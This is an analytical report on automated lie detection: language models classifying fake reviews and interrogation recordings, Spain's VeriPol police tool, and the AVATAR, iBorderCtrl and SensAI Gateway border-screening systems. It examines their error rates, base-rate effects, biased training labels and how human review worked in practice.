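Averaged over the prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly identified 98% of the genuine reviews and 16% of the fake ones. Reasoning models were less truth-biased on average, calling 59% of reviews true compared with 71% for other models, but this did not hold for every model. With the neutral prompt, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, called 92.5% of the reviews true, while the company's non-reasoning model, V3, called 60% true. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini identified 7% of the fake reviews.

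Changing the prompt could also turn one bias into the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, called 66.5% of the reviews true with the neutral prompt and 29% true when the prompt warned of deception. In a test with equal numbers of truths and lies, simple algebra gives its accuracy on the truths:

share of truths identified = overall accuracy + share called true − 50%

With the neutral prompt this is 69.5 + 66.5 − 50 = 86%, so the model wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine reviews. With the warning it is 59.5 + 29 − 50 = 38.5%, so the model wrongly flagged about 60%. Only the wording of the request had changed. An institution that used such a model would have to validate the prompt as well as the model, and do so again after every edit to the prompt.

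### Gemini and the accused trivia cheaters

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of Google's gemini-1.5-flash. The model judged audio or video recordings, so the speakers' words may not account for all its errors. According to Defense News, some recordings were mock interrogations of people accused of cheating in a trivia game.

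In these interrogations, Gemini classified more than three-quarters of the interviewees as having cheated and lied about it. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a Michigan State University news release, reports that in one of the studies the model identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, so it misclassified about four out of five honest people as liars.

An earlier preprint of *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* describes a strong "guilt bias" when people denied wrongdoing. This fault is especially bad in a screening interview, because most honest applicants will deny undisclosed debts, drug use or contact with foreign officials.

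The same model was truth-biased when people talked about their friends. It called 71.7% of those statements true and reached its best overall accuracy, 57.7%. If half of the statements were true, it identified about 79% of the truths and 36% of the lies. Testing it only on these statements would have suggested that it was truth-biased in general.

Longer recordings did not improve accuracy, which was about 42.7% on interviews averaging a little over two minutes, according to Cohen's news article about the research, *Can AI detect when a person is lying*. Markowitz and Levine note that people score above 70% on interviews of this sort, so the recordings evidently contained useful information that the model missed. The researchers also assigned identities to Gemini, such as an FBI analyst or a first-year student. Cohen reports that these changed how suspicious it was but did not make it meaningfully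 more accurate.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Judging a lie detector requires knowing its accuracy on both lies and honest statements. A firm could truthfully advertise that the Gemini system catches 86% of lies, or that GPT-4.1 recognizes 98% of honest statements, but buyers would learn little from either figure alone. The table applies each system's measured rates to a group in which half are lying and to one in which 1% are, as in the earlier example of 10,000 interviewees. It does not rank the models, because they judged different material.

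| Judge | Lies identified | Truths identified | Accuracy if half lie | Accuracy if 1% lie | Share of flags correct if 1% lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everyone honest | 0% | 100% | 50% | 99% | No flags |
| GPT-4.1, hotel reviews | 16% | 98% | 57% | 97% | 8% |
| o3, hotel reviews, with warning | 75% | 74% | 74.5% | 74% | 3% |
| Gemini, accused cheaters | 86% | 20% | 53% | 20% | 1% |

When few people lie, overall accuracy depends almost entirely on how often honest people are judged correctly, so a rule that calls everyone honest is highly accurate. In Markowitz and Levine's paper, Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was set at a realistic level, because it accused most people of lying when nearly all of them were honest.

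GPT-4.1 missed most lies, but its rare flags would be correct more often than o3's (last column). The 8% figure for GPT-4.1 is uncertain because it depends on about six genuine reviews that it wrongly flagged. Gemini's flags would be almost worthless, because about 1% of the people it flagged would be lying, the same share as in the whole group.

These biases would also determine human reviewers' workload. Under flag-only review of 10,000 interviewees, GPT-4.1 would send them about 214 cases and clear 84 of the 100 liars without human review. Gemini would send them about 8,055, which saves little work compared with reviewing everybody. Reviewers might also trust Gemini's verdicts too much, because the researchers had it write a rationale for each one, and a well-written rationale can sound convincing even when the system flags nearly everyone.

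### Whether better data would help

Loconte and colleagues make the best case for continuing this research. Their larger model did better than the smaller one, and training it on a mixture of data preserved its accuracy across three kinds of statement. They also cite a study in which people who judged stories only by their level of detail were 59% to 79% accurate. On this view, past failures partly reflect narrow training data and poor use of the available cues, and developers could fix both.

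Markowitz is much more doubtful. "There are no – reliable – diagnostic cues for deception detection," he told Defense News for a report on Pentagon plans for such software, and he said he had seen no evidence to the contrary for people or AI. He distrusts claims of 75% accuracy, partly because these systems often reflect human judgments, which are less accurate than that. He was more open to future progress in the university's release, where he said researchers and professionals needed to make major improvements before AI could handle the task.

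The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a cue can be useful in one setting and unreliable across several. FLAN-T5's 83% on opinions is far too high to be luck, so those statements must have contained cues it could learn. But the features that separated truths from lies often reversed in other settings, as one would expect if Markowitz is right to doubt that cues hold everywhere. More data of the same sort would help a model detect insincere opinions about abortion, but not lies by visa applicants.

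Useful data would have to come from the setting where an institution wants to use the model, with reliable labels for who lied. Agencies seldom have such labels, because they eventually catch only some liars. Their records count the rest as honest, and a model trained on those records would learn to clear similar liars. Researchers can know who lied by telling volunteers to lie, but the volunteers have no career or visa at stake.

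Newer models might still do better. These experiments used models released no later than 2025, and Barkett and colleagues expected new ones to make their results outdated. No publication title listed in Markowitz's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) suggests a repeat of the Gemini studies with a later model. A fair test of a 2026 model would use new interviews that could not have been in its training data, and would report its accuracy on lies and on truths separately.

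## VeriPol, the Spanish police tool that scored robbery reports

Spain's National Police applied word-based deception detection to real statements by people with something to lose. In 2018 the force introduced VeriPol, which used the text of a robbery report to estimate the probability that the robbery had never happened. An officer took the complaint and wrote it up, and the software scored the officer's text without interviewing anyone.

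Miguel Camacho-Collados developed VeriPol with three university researchers. According to *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police* (Rodríguez Mega, 2019), he had worked as a police inspector in Granada, where fake robbery complaints took up much of his team's time. People often invent a robbery to claim insurance on a phone or cash, and filing a false report is a crime in Spain. *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) describes how the tool worked.

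### What the software counted

The developers reduced each word to its dictionary form and dropped common function words. They also removed the names of provinces and regions. Police in some places detected far more false reports than police elsewhere, which experts attributed to the officers' skill and priorities. A model that included place names could have learned where police looked hardest for false reports.

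VeriPol counted the remaining words, along with sentences and grammatical categories such as negations. An algorithm selected the most useful counts, and a logistic model like the earlier toy example converted them into a probability. Single words had modest effects. In a report that would otherwise score 50%, the word "lawyer" raised the score to 61%, and "bus" lowered it to 37%.

| Part of the report | Raised the probability of a lie | Lowered it |
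|---|---|---|
| The attack | From behind, by someone in a helmet | Shouting, grabbing, wrestling |
| The property | iPhone, cash, insurance, phone contract | Neck chain, pendant |
| The attacker | Complainant could not see or recognize them | Beard, hair, build, age |
| The aftermath | No injuries or medical visit | Doctor, neighbor, police officer |
| The text | Short, with many negations | Long and detailed |

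The developers concluded that true reports contain more detail, as most theories of lying predict. RAND found that liars use "I" less often, but VeriPol could not use this cue because officers write about the complainant in the third person.

The developers trained VeriPol on 1,122 reports from 2015, 588 labeled "false" and 534 labeled "true". They tested it by scoring each report with a model trained on the others, and 91.5% of the results matched the labels. VeriPol identified 545 of the false reports and wrongly flagged 52 (9.7%) of the true ones.

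The test may have been too easy. The settings in the paper imply that the algorithm selected 160 features and that the developers used the same number throughout, which suggests that it selected them once, from all 1,122 reports. If so, the developers tested VeriPol on reports they had already used to select its features, and it would probably be less accurate on new reports.

Two expert officers also judged 659 of the reports. They agreed with the labels 76% and 73% of the time, against 93% for VeriPol on the same reports. One officer called 37% of the true reports false, and the other 61%. Bond and DePaulo's judges tended to believe people, but these officers tended to do the opposite. VeriPol wrongly flagged 11% of the true reports and missed 4% of the false ones. (In 2020 AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* swapped these two error rates, which made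 the tool look safer for honest complainants than it was.)

### Where the labels came from

All of these percentages measure agreement with labels from the police. According to the developers, an officer with long experience of interrogation and lie detection spent two years classifying the reports and discarded many uncertain ones. Police gave a fuller account to a University of Valencia team that examined the tool for a human rights organization. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reports that the examples came from closed cases in which police had either proof that the report was false, in particular the complainant's admission, or evidence that the robbery took place.

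That is better than an officer's hunch. But police still decide whom to question again and which robberies they can verify, and both decisions affect what the software learns:

1. A complainant describes a robbery, and an officer writes it down.
2. Police become suspicious of some reports and question those complainants again. They are unlikely to get a confession from a liar whom nobody suspects.
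3. Some of the people they question confess, and their reports become examples of lies. A liar who keeps denying it may supply no example, and an honest person who gives in under pressure supplies a wrong one.
4. Other reports become examples of the truth because police find evidence of the robbery. In 2015 more than 81% of recorded robbery cases remained open, so most honest victims probably supplied no example either.
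5. The software learns which words separate the two groups, and the developers test it against labels produced in the same way.

A lie good enough to fool the police in 2015 would therefore be missing from both the training and test data, so VeriPol's measured accuracy would not have fallen even if the tool had missed every such lie.

The fourth step may have harmed honest people as well. Suppose a man in a motorcycle helmet snatches a woman's bag from behind. She cannot describe his face, so police will probably never find him, and her report will not become an example of a true report. A doctor's note, a neighbor who saw the attack or a description of the robber's beard makes a robbery easier to prove, and all of these lowered VeriPol's score. The software may partly have learned to tell which robberies police could verify. If so, it would have treated the victims with the least evidence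 as the most likely to be lying. Nobody has published a test of this.

The labels on these reports at least apply to real complaints. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues fairly point out that earlier researchers had mostly used texts written for experiments.

### The officer's words

VeriPol had access only to the reports officers wrote, in which they changed the complainant's wording a good deal. "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says," one officer told AlgorithmWatch, adding that most sentences had to start with "that". VeriPol training included teaching officers to write in a way the software could process.

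An officer who doubts a story may write it up differently, whether or not they mean to. Martínez Garay's team warned that if the resulting text resembled earlier false reports, VeriPol would flag it. The score would then reflect the officer's suspicion while looking like independent support for it. The officer's questions also affect what goes into the report. A line such as "did not attend a medical facility" may appear because the officer asked about injuries, and negations of this kind counted against the complainant.

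In VeriPol's model, one of the strongest signs of a lie was the share of the text taken up by the word "disregard". The word comes from a legal warning, printed in every report, about making statements in disregard of the truth. It takes up a larger share of a short report, so its share effectively measured the report's length. A complainant could get a worse score because an officer in a hurry wrote a shorter report.

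The police told the Valencia team that they knew about these problems and that this was one reason the score never decided a case. If a complainant spoke another language, VeriPol analyzed a Spanish version. The team found no evidence that anyone had checked whether its accuracy varied with age, education or origin.

### Two weeks in Murcia and Málaga

In June 2017 the developers tested VeriPol in ten police departments, four in Murcia and six in Málaga, for five days in each city. Two specialist officers installed the software, trained local staff and supervised the work. VeriPol scored all new robbery reports and all robbery cases from 2017 that were still open. Police then questioned complainants whose reports had high scores and closed a case as false only if the complainant confessed.

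In the paper's text, police closed 25 false cases in Murcia and 39 in Málaga, but the table lists 31 and 49. The confession rates, 81.58% and 84.78%, match 31 of 38 people in Murcia and 39 of 46 in Málaga, so the text may be wrong about Murcia and the table about Málaga. Either way, police closed far more false cases than the June averages for 2008 to 2016, which were 3.33 in Murcia and 12.14 in Málaga.

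This comparison favors the software because, in an ordinary June, police did not have visiting specialists to help them work through about five months of open cases. No other group of officers went through a similar backlog without VeriPol, so the pilot cannot separate the software's effect from that of the extra attention. As Martínez Garay notes, the developers also did not say how many reports VeriPol scored or how many it flagged. They describe no follow-up of reports with low scores, so the pilot does not show how many lies the software missed.

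The developers combined the two rates into 83.54% and called it a lower bound on the share of flags that were correct, since some liars would have refused to confess. The high confession rate is the best evidence for VeriPol, but 83.54% is a lower bound only if no honest person confessed and police questioned everyone the software flagged, or at least a representative sample of them. If officers picked the most suspicious people among those with high scores, the confession rate partly reflects their judgment.

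### How many reports are false?

In 2015 police proved that 3.98% of robbery reports were false. The developers suspected that the real figure was much higher, citing the number of cases that remained open. Their rough estimate was 57%, based on the department that had cleared the most false reports. Martínez Garay's team replied that an unsolved robbery may simply be hard to solve, especially if it was quick and the attacker was a stranger.

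The dispute matters because the probability that a flagged report is false depends on how common false reports are. The table applies VeriPol's published error rates to 30,000 reports, roughly the number of violent street robberies reported in Spain each year.

| If the share of false reports is… | Liars flagged | Honest victims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,112 | 2,804 | 28% |
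| 57% | 15,849 | 1,256 | 93% |

Later police figures give little support to the 57% estimate. In 2019 police used VeriPol on 49,702 complaints, which also included pickpocketing and purse snatching, and 2,338 of them (4.7%) led to a case for faking a crime. The software was not the only basis for those cases. The Valencia team concluded that either false reports were much rarer than the developers believed, or VeriPol was missing most of them.

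A ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20. At the published error rate, it would have flagged almost 10% of honest complaints, in addition to any false ones it caught. Either police stations used a stricter threshold than the developers did, or the source was counting the cases police opened instead of the software's flags.

### A button that officers could ignore

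After the pilot, the police added VeriPol to their system for handling complaints. By 2020 it was available in about 240 stations. An investigating officer, not the one who had taken the complaint, could press a button and get a percentage score. The complaint went to investigators whatever the score. If the score was high, or the officer was suspicious anyway, the officer could call the complainant in for another interview.

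The developers left every decision to the officers. They noted that many of the true reports VeriPol wrongly flagged had scores near 50%, and suggested that officers adjust the threshold or use the scores to set priorities. José Camacho-Collados, another developer, described the tool to Digital Trends as "a complement to police expertise". The police told the Valencia team that they would rather accept some false reports than leave a real victim without protection.

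In principle this was case-by-case review, and a second interview could produce evidence that the software did not have. But there was no protocol on when to use VeriPol or what to do with a score. An officer who called back only the people with high scores would in effect have been doing flag-only review. The police said they had avoided making VeriPol compulsory partly because officers might turn against it and partly because nobody had evaluated it properly.

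Trainers taught 670 officers, who were supposed to teach their colleagues. The course mainly covered how to interview suspected liars politely, since they might be innocent. All 21 officers who answered a questionnaire after the pilot found the tool useful. Later accounts were less favorable. Officers told AlgorithmWatch that many had not received proper training and that some found VeriPol inaccurate. Two of the three officers whose views reached the Valencia team called it unreliable, though three officers can't represent the force.

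The software also grew out of date. Its creators had let the police use it for free but wanted payment for monitoring and updating it, and the two sides were still negotiating when the Valencia team finished its research in November 2022. Apart from about 1,000 reports added in the first year, VeriPol had received no new data since 2018. The police said they did not want to encourage its use without updates, because thieves' preferred targets change. In the first ten months of 2022, officers used it on only 3,762 complaints.

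### Did it scare off liars?

VeriPol's defenders also hoped that people would lie less if they knew about it. Camacho-Collados made this argument in Cardiff University's *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text*. Deterring lies would be a benefit even if the tool's scores were mediocre. In early 2019 a police commissioner said that detected false reports had fallen by 40% in the first two months of the year, possibly because of publicity about the tool.

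The fall was much smaller over the whole year. According to police data in Martínez Garay's report, the number of violent robbery reports that police found to be fake fell 7%, from 1,306 in 2018 to 1,212 in 2019. It had been falling since 2015, three years before the rollout. It dropped sharply in 2020, but Spain was in lockdown for part of that year. The Valencia team adds that a legal change in 2015, as the Supreme Court has interpreted it since 2018, made most fake robbery reports unpunishable if they named no culprit. Officers may therefore have had less reason to record them.

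The claims about deterrence also make it hard to show that VeriPol has failed, because its developers counted a rise in detected lies as a success in the pilot, and the police also presented a fall as a success after the rollout.

### Why the police stopped using it

The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024, the Interior Ministry confirmed in response to an information request from a Spanish investigative newsroom. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), the ministry said the police stopped because the tool had no validity in judicial proceedings.

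This explanation is odd because the police had always presented the score as a lead for investigators, and investigators can follow leads that no court would accept as evidence. The ministry did not say that VeriPol was inaccurate. The Valencia team had published its criticisms a few weeks earlier. In July, the European Union had published its AI Act, which treats police lie detectors as high-risk. Civio notes both events, but there is no evidence that either caused the decision.

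The ministry has also kept most of the records private. Civio asked for technical details in February 2023, and Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release them, but the newsroom received only links to press releases. In December 2024 the ministry refused to say how many complaints VeriPol had flagged. Even that figure would not show how well the tool worked. The police told the Valencia team that they could not identify which of the false reports they detected in 2022 had gone through VeriPol.

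## Border kiosks: AVATAR, iBorderCtrl and their successors

Most border screening systems interview travelers automatically and assess them by their voice, eyes, face or pulse, making little use of what they say. VeriPol, by contrast, scored words and did not conduct interviews.

| System | Who asks the questions | What the software scores | Does it analyze words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVATAR in Nogales, 2011–12 | On-screen figure with a branching script | Sound of the voice | No, it recognized only "yes", "no" and "repeat" |
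| AVATAR as offered to airports, 2019 | On-screen figure with preset questions | Face, voice and other signals | Reportedly, alongside the other signals |
| iBorderCtrl, 2018–19 | Animated guard on a home computer | Face, gaze and posture | No |
| SensAI Gateway, 2026 | Avatar or text interface with adaptive questions | Bodily responses estimated from video | Not for its risk indicators, by the company's account |

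### A border guard on a screen

AVATAR, the Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time, is a kiosk with a talking face. Jay Nunamaker of the University of Arizona led its development, according to Eller College of Management's *Deception Detection Tool Created by UA Regents Professor Profiled in Financial Times* (2019).

At the kiosk, a traveler answers questions on topics such as weapons or fruit in their luggage while sensors record their eyes, voice, gestures and posture. Some questions are innocuous. San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) explains that these establish how the person normally reacts, so that someone who is merely nervous about flying does not look like a liar.

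Scientists from Arizona founded Discern Science International in 2018 to sell AVATAR to airports. According to the Financial Times article *AI lie detector developed for airport security* (2019), AVATAR classifies each traveler as green, yellow or red. Green travelers continue without further checks, and a human guard questions everyone else.

There is a reasonable case for trying border kiosks. Most officers at a busy crossing have less than 20 seconds to first judge a passenger's honesty, according to *Unobtrusive Deception Detection*, a review chapter on the technology. A kiosk can ask everyone the same questions without getting tired, so officers could spend more time on fewer people. Nunamaker (2015), in *From Lab to Field*, called AVATAR a "force multiplier" for this reason.

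### 258 interviews in Nogales

AVATAR interviewed 258 volunteers in two tests in 2011 and 2012 at an enrollment center in Nogales, Arizona. They were applying to SENTRI, which gives pre-approved travelers faster passage across the US-Mexico border. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by the system's developers Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, describes both tests in detail. The applicants had already passed checks against criminal, customs, immigration and terrorism databases, and officers rejected few people at the interview stage.

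The developers adapted the standard interview, turning open-ended questions into yes-or-no ones such as "Have you ever used illegal drugs?" This made speech recognition manageable, but it also left almost no words to analyze. AVATAR judged how an answer sounded:

1. The kiosk recorded each answer and measured several features of the voice.
2. The software compared these with the applicant's own normal readings, so it did not treat a naturally tense voice as suspicious.
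3. If all the features were normal, the answer was green. One abnormal feature made it orange (yellow in the second test), and more than one made it red.
4. An officer could see the answers and colors on a tablet and decide what to ask about in the standard interview.

Nunamaker and colleagues write that the software flagged only "very large deviations" from a person's normal voice. Yet in the second test it flagged 39% of 1,577 answers, or about five per applicant, and in one interview it flagged 16 of 21 answers.

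Suppose an airport had sent every traveler with at least one flagged answer to an officer. If flags occurred independently, the share of travelers with 13 green answers, about the average number in the second test, would be

share with no flags = 0.61¹³ ≈ 0.002

so hardly anybody would have walked through. Sending only people with a red answer to an officer would still have stopped about 40%. Real flags probably cluster in some people, and developers can combine answers in less crude ways, so these are not forecasts for the airport version. They do show how easily a long interview can turn a moderate rate of false alarms per answer into a very high rate per person.

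Nobody knew which applicants had lied, so the test could not measure accuracy, and the developers left that for later studies. But the applicants were low-risk, and their voices could change for many innocent reasons. One Mexican citizen stopped to ask whether the United States counted as a foreign country. A question about other names confused people who had changed their surname when they married.

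The kiosk also recorded some wrong answers for reasons unrelated to honesty. In the first test, the software mistook "yes" for "no", or the reverse, many times. One woman realized she should have answered differently but found no way to correct her answer. An officer reading the tablet could have mistaken either kind of error for an inconsistency in the application.

The developers found no significant difference in risk ratings between American and Mexican citizens, or between interviews in English and in Spanish, and concluded that there was no cultural bias. This is only mildly reassuring, because software that flagged four answers in ten at random would also treat every group alike. Equal flagging rates can hide unequal accuracy if the software flags more of one group's honest answers and clears more of its lies.

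### What the officers did with the flags

In Nogales an officer still gave every applicant an ordinary interview, so a human reviewed each case. The officer had documents, could search government databases and could ask follow-up questions. In principle, this was a good check on the software.

In practice, many officers barely used the tablet application. The field notes of Nunamaker and colleagues describe officers who had received no formal training, and some who did not know the application existed. One thought "voice quality" meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer. Officers trained to look for other signs of lying sometimes ignored the voice scores, and going through one person's flags on the tablet could take a dozen clicks.

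Some officers interviewed applicants before sending them to the kiosk, which duplicated work that AVATAR was supposed to save. Others told applicants how to respond to the kiosk. The developers had hoped for more than 1,000 interviews in the second test, according to Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station*, but got 124, largely because the kiosk had to share a working office.

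None of this shows that officers would have corrected AVATAR's errors if they had relied on it. They could treat it as a university experiment, and the kiosk did not decide anyone's application. Automation bias is a greater danger when a busy institution expects its staff to act on the flags.

### Where the claimed accuracy comes from

Three accuracy ranges for AVATAR have circulated, all above the 54% for unaided people. Verdict attributed a range of 70% to 92% to Discern, while the company gave the Financial Times a range of 80% to 85%. CT Strategies' *‘AVATAR’ Technology Utilizes Artificial Intelligence to Interview Border Crossers* gives an average of 60% to 75%.

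Neither news outlet tied Discern's figures of 70% to 92% to a particular experiment, so their origin is unclear. Comparing them with the known tests at least shows which tests could have produced such numbers.

| Test | Who took part | What they lied about | Could it measure accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment, published 2016 | Experimental subjects | A mock crime that some had committed | Yes |
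| Nogales, 2011–12 | 258 low-risk applicants | Unknown | No |
| Bucharest airport, around 2014 | Arriving passengers | Unknown | Not without separate proof of who lied |
| Mock customs check in Ottawa | 82 volunteers | Pretend drugs that half of them carried | Yes |

The Nogales tests can be ruled out as the source of CT Strategies' estimate, although the firm presented it as the rate achieved "since the pilot", which could suggest that fieldwork supported it. *UA-developed avatar is helping to screen new arrivals at Bucharest airport* (2014) reports that the kiosk there asked arriving passengers visa questions in their own languages and gave border guards a summary. This was useful practice in running a kiosk, but it did not establish which passengers had lied.

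The laboratory experiment avoided this problem. In *Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Deception Detection* (2016), Elkins, Proudfoot and colleagues had some subjects commit a mock crime and tested whether sensor signals could separate them from innocent subjects. Measurements of the skin's electrical activity confirmed that the interviews caused arousal. This was a necessary first step, but *Unobtrusive Deception Detection* points out that honest people can also become aroused when someone in authority questions or accuses them. The developers also tested an early version in 2012 on border guards from several EU countries.

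In Ottawa the kiosk asked 17 questions while icons for drugs, guns, other weapons and explosives appeared in the corners of the screen. Eye tracking worked best, because the pretend smugglers tended to avoid looking at the drug icon. A real smuggler might do the same, but this cue works only if the screen shows what the traveler is hiding, and there is no obvious icon for a false reason for a visit. A smuggler who had read San Diego State University's account would also know to look at every icon.

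Much of the spread in the claimed accuracy rates may come from the small size of the experiments. If AVATAR were correct about 81% of people, the middle of Discern's range, most tests on 82 people would give a result between about 73% and 89%, purely because of who took part. The average across all the tests, reported with the number of people in each, would be more informative than the highest and lowest results.

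Comparing AVATAR's accuracy with Bond and DePaulo's 54% doesn't establish that it beats border officers. To test that, officers would have to assess the same travelers, with access to their documents and a chance to ask questions.

The closest thing to an outside evaluation of AVATAR was the Ottawa experiment, which the Canada Border Services Agency ran with both of the universities developing the system, according to the catalogue record for Gorodnichy (2018), *Design and evaluation of biometric-enabled interview assisting traveller screening technology*. The agency was a potential customer and had no evident reason to favour the product, but the developers' involvement means this was not an independent replication.

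The partners judged AVATAR differently. In April 2018 Aaron Elkins, one of the developers, said that it was "fully ready for implementation". The next year, the Canadian agency told the Financial Times that the experiment and the technology had "a number of significant limitations" and that field testing was not a priority. The agency also said that it had tested the kiosk only in a laboratory setting, whereas San Diego State University had said that the experiment took place in an airport.

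Speed was another obstacle. Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use* reports this finding about a system promoted mainly as a way to save officers' time. Asking 17 questions may be quick for a visa interview, but it takes far longer than a 20-second passport check.

### An earlier plan to use the words

Judee Burgoon and Nunamaker, two of the people behind AVATAR, had earlier worked on a word-based method for the same setting. *Detecting deception in secondary screening interviews using linguistic analysis* (Twitchell, Jensen, Burgoon and Nunamaker, 2004) proposed it for secondary screening, the longer interview that follows when the first check raises a concern.

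They combined message feature mining with speech act profiling. Message feature mining uses machine learning to classify how deceptive each message is likely to be from cues in it, much as the models in RAND's experiment did with transcripts. Speech act profiling covers the whole conversation. A speech act is what someone does by saying something, such as asking, answering or agreeing, and a profile shows how much of each a person does. An unusual amount of evasion might show up in a profile even if no single sentence looked odd.

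Twitchell and colleagues claimed only that the methods had shown promise and "may aid" in detecting deception. They intended the methods to be part of a set of tools and did not present them as a finished lie detector for airports.

Word analysis is better suited to secondary screening than to a quick kiosk interview, because the traveler says more. But it would miss liars whom the first check had cleared, because they would never reach the longer interview. AVATAR's yes-or-no format in Nogales could handle applicants quickly and in two languages, but liars and truthful applicants both answered "no", which left no difference in wording to analyze.

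### iBorderCtrl and the guard on the webcam

The European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that moved part of the border interview to the traveler's home. The project had thirteen partners, and researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University developed its lie detector, Silent Talker. The pilot involved Hungary, Greece and Latvia and was due to last six months, according to Engadget's *Experimental AI lie detector will help screen EU travelers*.

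A traveler uploaded a passport, visa and proof of funds, then answered questions from an animated guard over a webcam. The software looked for lies in small facial movements, gaze and posture, but did not judge the wording of the answers. The traveler then received a QR code. At the border, a guard scanned the code, took fingerprints, compared the traveler's face with the passport and saw a score out of 100. The software could label the traveler medium or high risk, depending on how many answers it judged false.

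The European Commission said that iBorderCtrl matched its animated guard to the traveler's gender, ethnicity and language (Popular Science, *Here’s how an AI lie detector can tell when you’re fibbing*). Matching the guard may put people at ease, but it gives up one advantage of an automated interviewer, which is that everyone faces the same one. Changing the guard from group to group could also change people's expressions for reasons unrelated to lying. In Nogales, AVATAR's developers kept the same face for English and Spanish partly because they were still studying such effects.

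Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation, told The Intercept (*We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*, 2019) that there was no evidence that monitoring facial "microgestures" accurately measures lying. The Manchester researchers had tested the system on 32 people and reported 75% accuracy. If each person counted once, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 60% and 90%. The researchers acknowledged that the sample had fewer women than men and fewer Asian or Arabic participants than white Europeans.

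### Four false answers out of sixteen

A reporter for The Intercept took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly. The software judged four of the answers false and gave her a score of 48.

One person's result cannot establish an error rate, but this one is what the developers' own figure would predict. If the software judged 75% of honest answers correctly, an honest traveler would on average get four of 16 wrong. With independent errors, the chance of getting through without a false answer would be

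0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.01

or about one in a hundred. For 90% of honest travelers to get a clean result, the software would have to judge 99.3% of their answers correctly. A border agency could tolerate a few false answers instead, but then a traveler who told one important lie among 15 true answers would look better than the honest reporter did.

The Hungarian policeman who looked at the result said that it suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. The reporter's case therefore provides no evidence that these checks would have cleared her, or that they would have caught a real liar.

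The officials did not show her the result, and she obtained it only through a data access request. Most travelers would not know that there was a score to challenge. The project's website argued that problems of discrimination and dignity "cannot occur" because the test was voluntary. Consent may make an experiment more acceptable, but it cannot make the software equally accurate for everyone who consents. (The EU's AI Act, which came later, classes lie detectors for border control as high-risk.)

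AlgorithmWatch noted that iBorderCtrl also promised to reduce officers' workload and their "subjective errors", and saw a risk of automation bias. Officers will find it harder to overrule the score if their agency presents it as a correction to their subjective judgment.

### The lawsuit over the documents

Critics wanted to know why the EU had funded this technology and how the project had dealt with its ethical problems. The Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, used freedom of information laws to obtain hundreds of pages, but many were completely blacked out.

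In *Breyer v REA*, Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the funding, for access to project documents. The EU's General Court ruled in December 2021 that the agency had to reconsider some of its refusals but could withhold material to protect the partners' commercial interests. The court did not accept that the public interest in the technology outweighed those interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

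The case was about access to documents, so neither court decided whether the lie detector worked or whether a border agency could lawfully use it. The outcome still affects what outsiders can learn about accuracy, because a company or university can receive public money to develop a system for judging people and keep some of the details confidential on commercial grounds.

Neither project became a standard part of border control. Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium*, a Hungarian article that draws on MIT Technology Review, reported in 2026 that both had quietly died out.

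### SensAI Gateway

The automated border interviewer has returned as a commercial product. On November 5, 2026, SensAI Veritas (2026) announced SensAI Gateway, which it offers for border control, prison visits and airline crew screening, among other uses. An avatar or a text interface asks questions and adapts them during the interview, while a standard camera films the person.

The company says its software analyzes responses of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heartbeat without conscious effort. According to Biometric Update's *SensAI Veritas expands security screening platform with real-time risk analysis*, the signals it measures include changes in blood flow and heart rate variability, which is the variation in the time between beats. Video can reveal a pulse because each beat slightly changes the color of the skin.

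A customer could check the camera's readings against a medical sensor. Agreement would show that the software measures a pulse, but the customer would still need interviews with known liars and known truth-tellers to find out whether the pulse reveals lies. Biometric Update notes that stress and mental effort also change these responses. A traveler might show the same changes while thinking hard about a question in a foreign language.

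Adaptive questions make the software's measurements harder to interpret because they can cause some of the anxiety being measured. If the software detects a response to a question about money and asks three more about it, an honest person may grow more anxious because the questions suggest suspicion. AVATAR's fixed questions avoided some of this problem, since travelers who gave the same answers got the same interview.

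SensAI Veritas calls its older interview product "proven" but gives no accuracy figure for either product in the announcement, so for now Gateway's ability to detect lies is the vendor's claim. The company sensibly warns that the indicators are not proof of deception. It also argues that comparing people with their own response patterns, and leaving out facial expressions and voice, should reduce demographic and cultural bias. AVATAR also used personal baselines, yet it flagged more than a third of the answers in Nogales.

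### Who the officer never questions

SensAI's slogan for Gateway is "Autonomous Triage. Human Decision." The software sends each person to routine clearance or further assessment under rules the customer sets. Officers can use the company's other product for a second interview. They have final authority and can log when they overrule the software.

Under this flag-only review, a person sent to routine clearance may still meet an officer who checks a passport, but that officer has no reason to examine whether the person lied in the interview. AVATAR's airport design treated green travelers the same way. If Discern's range of 70% to 92% applied to liars, the kiosk would have cleared 8 to 30 of every 100 liars without further questions. iBorderCtrl is a less clear case because a guard saw every traveler and every score, but it also reserved the closer look for people the software had marked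 as risky.

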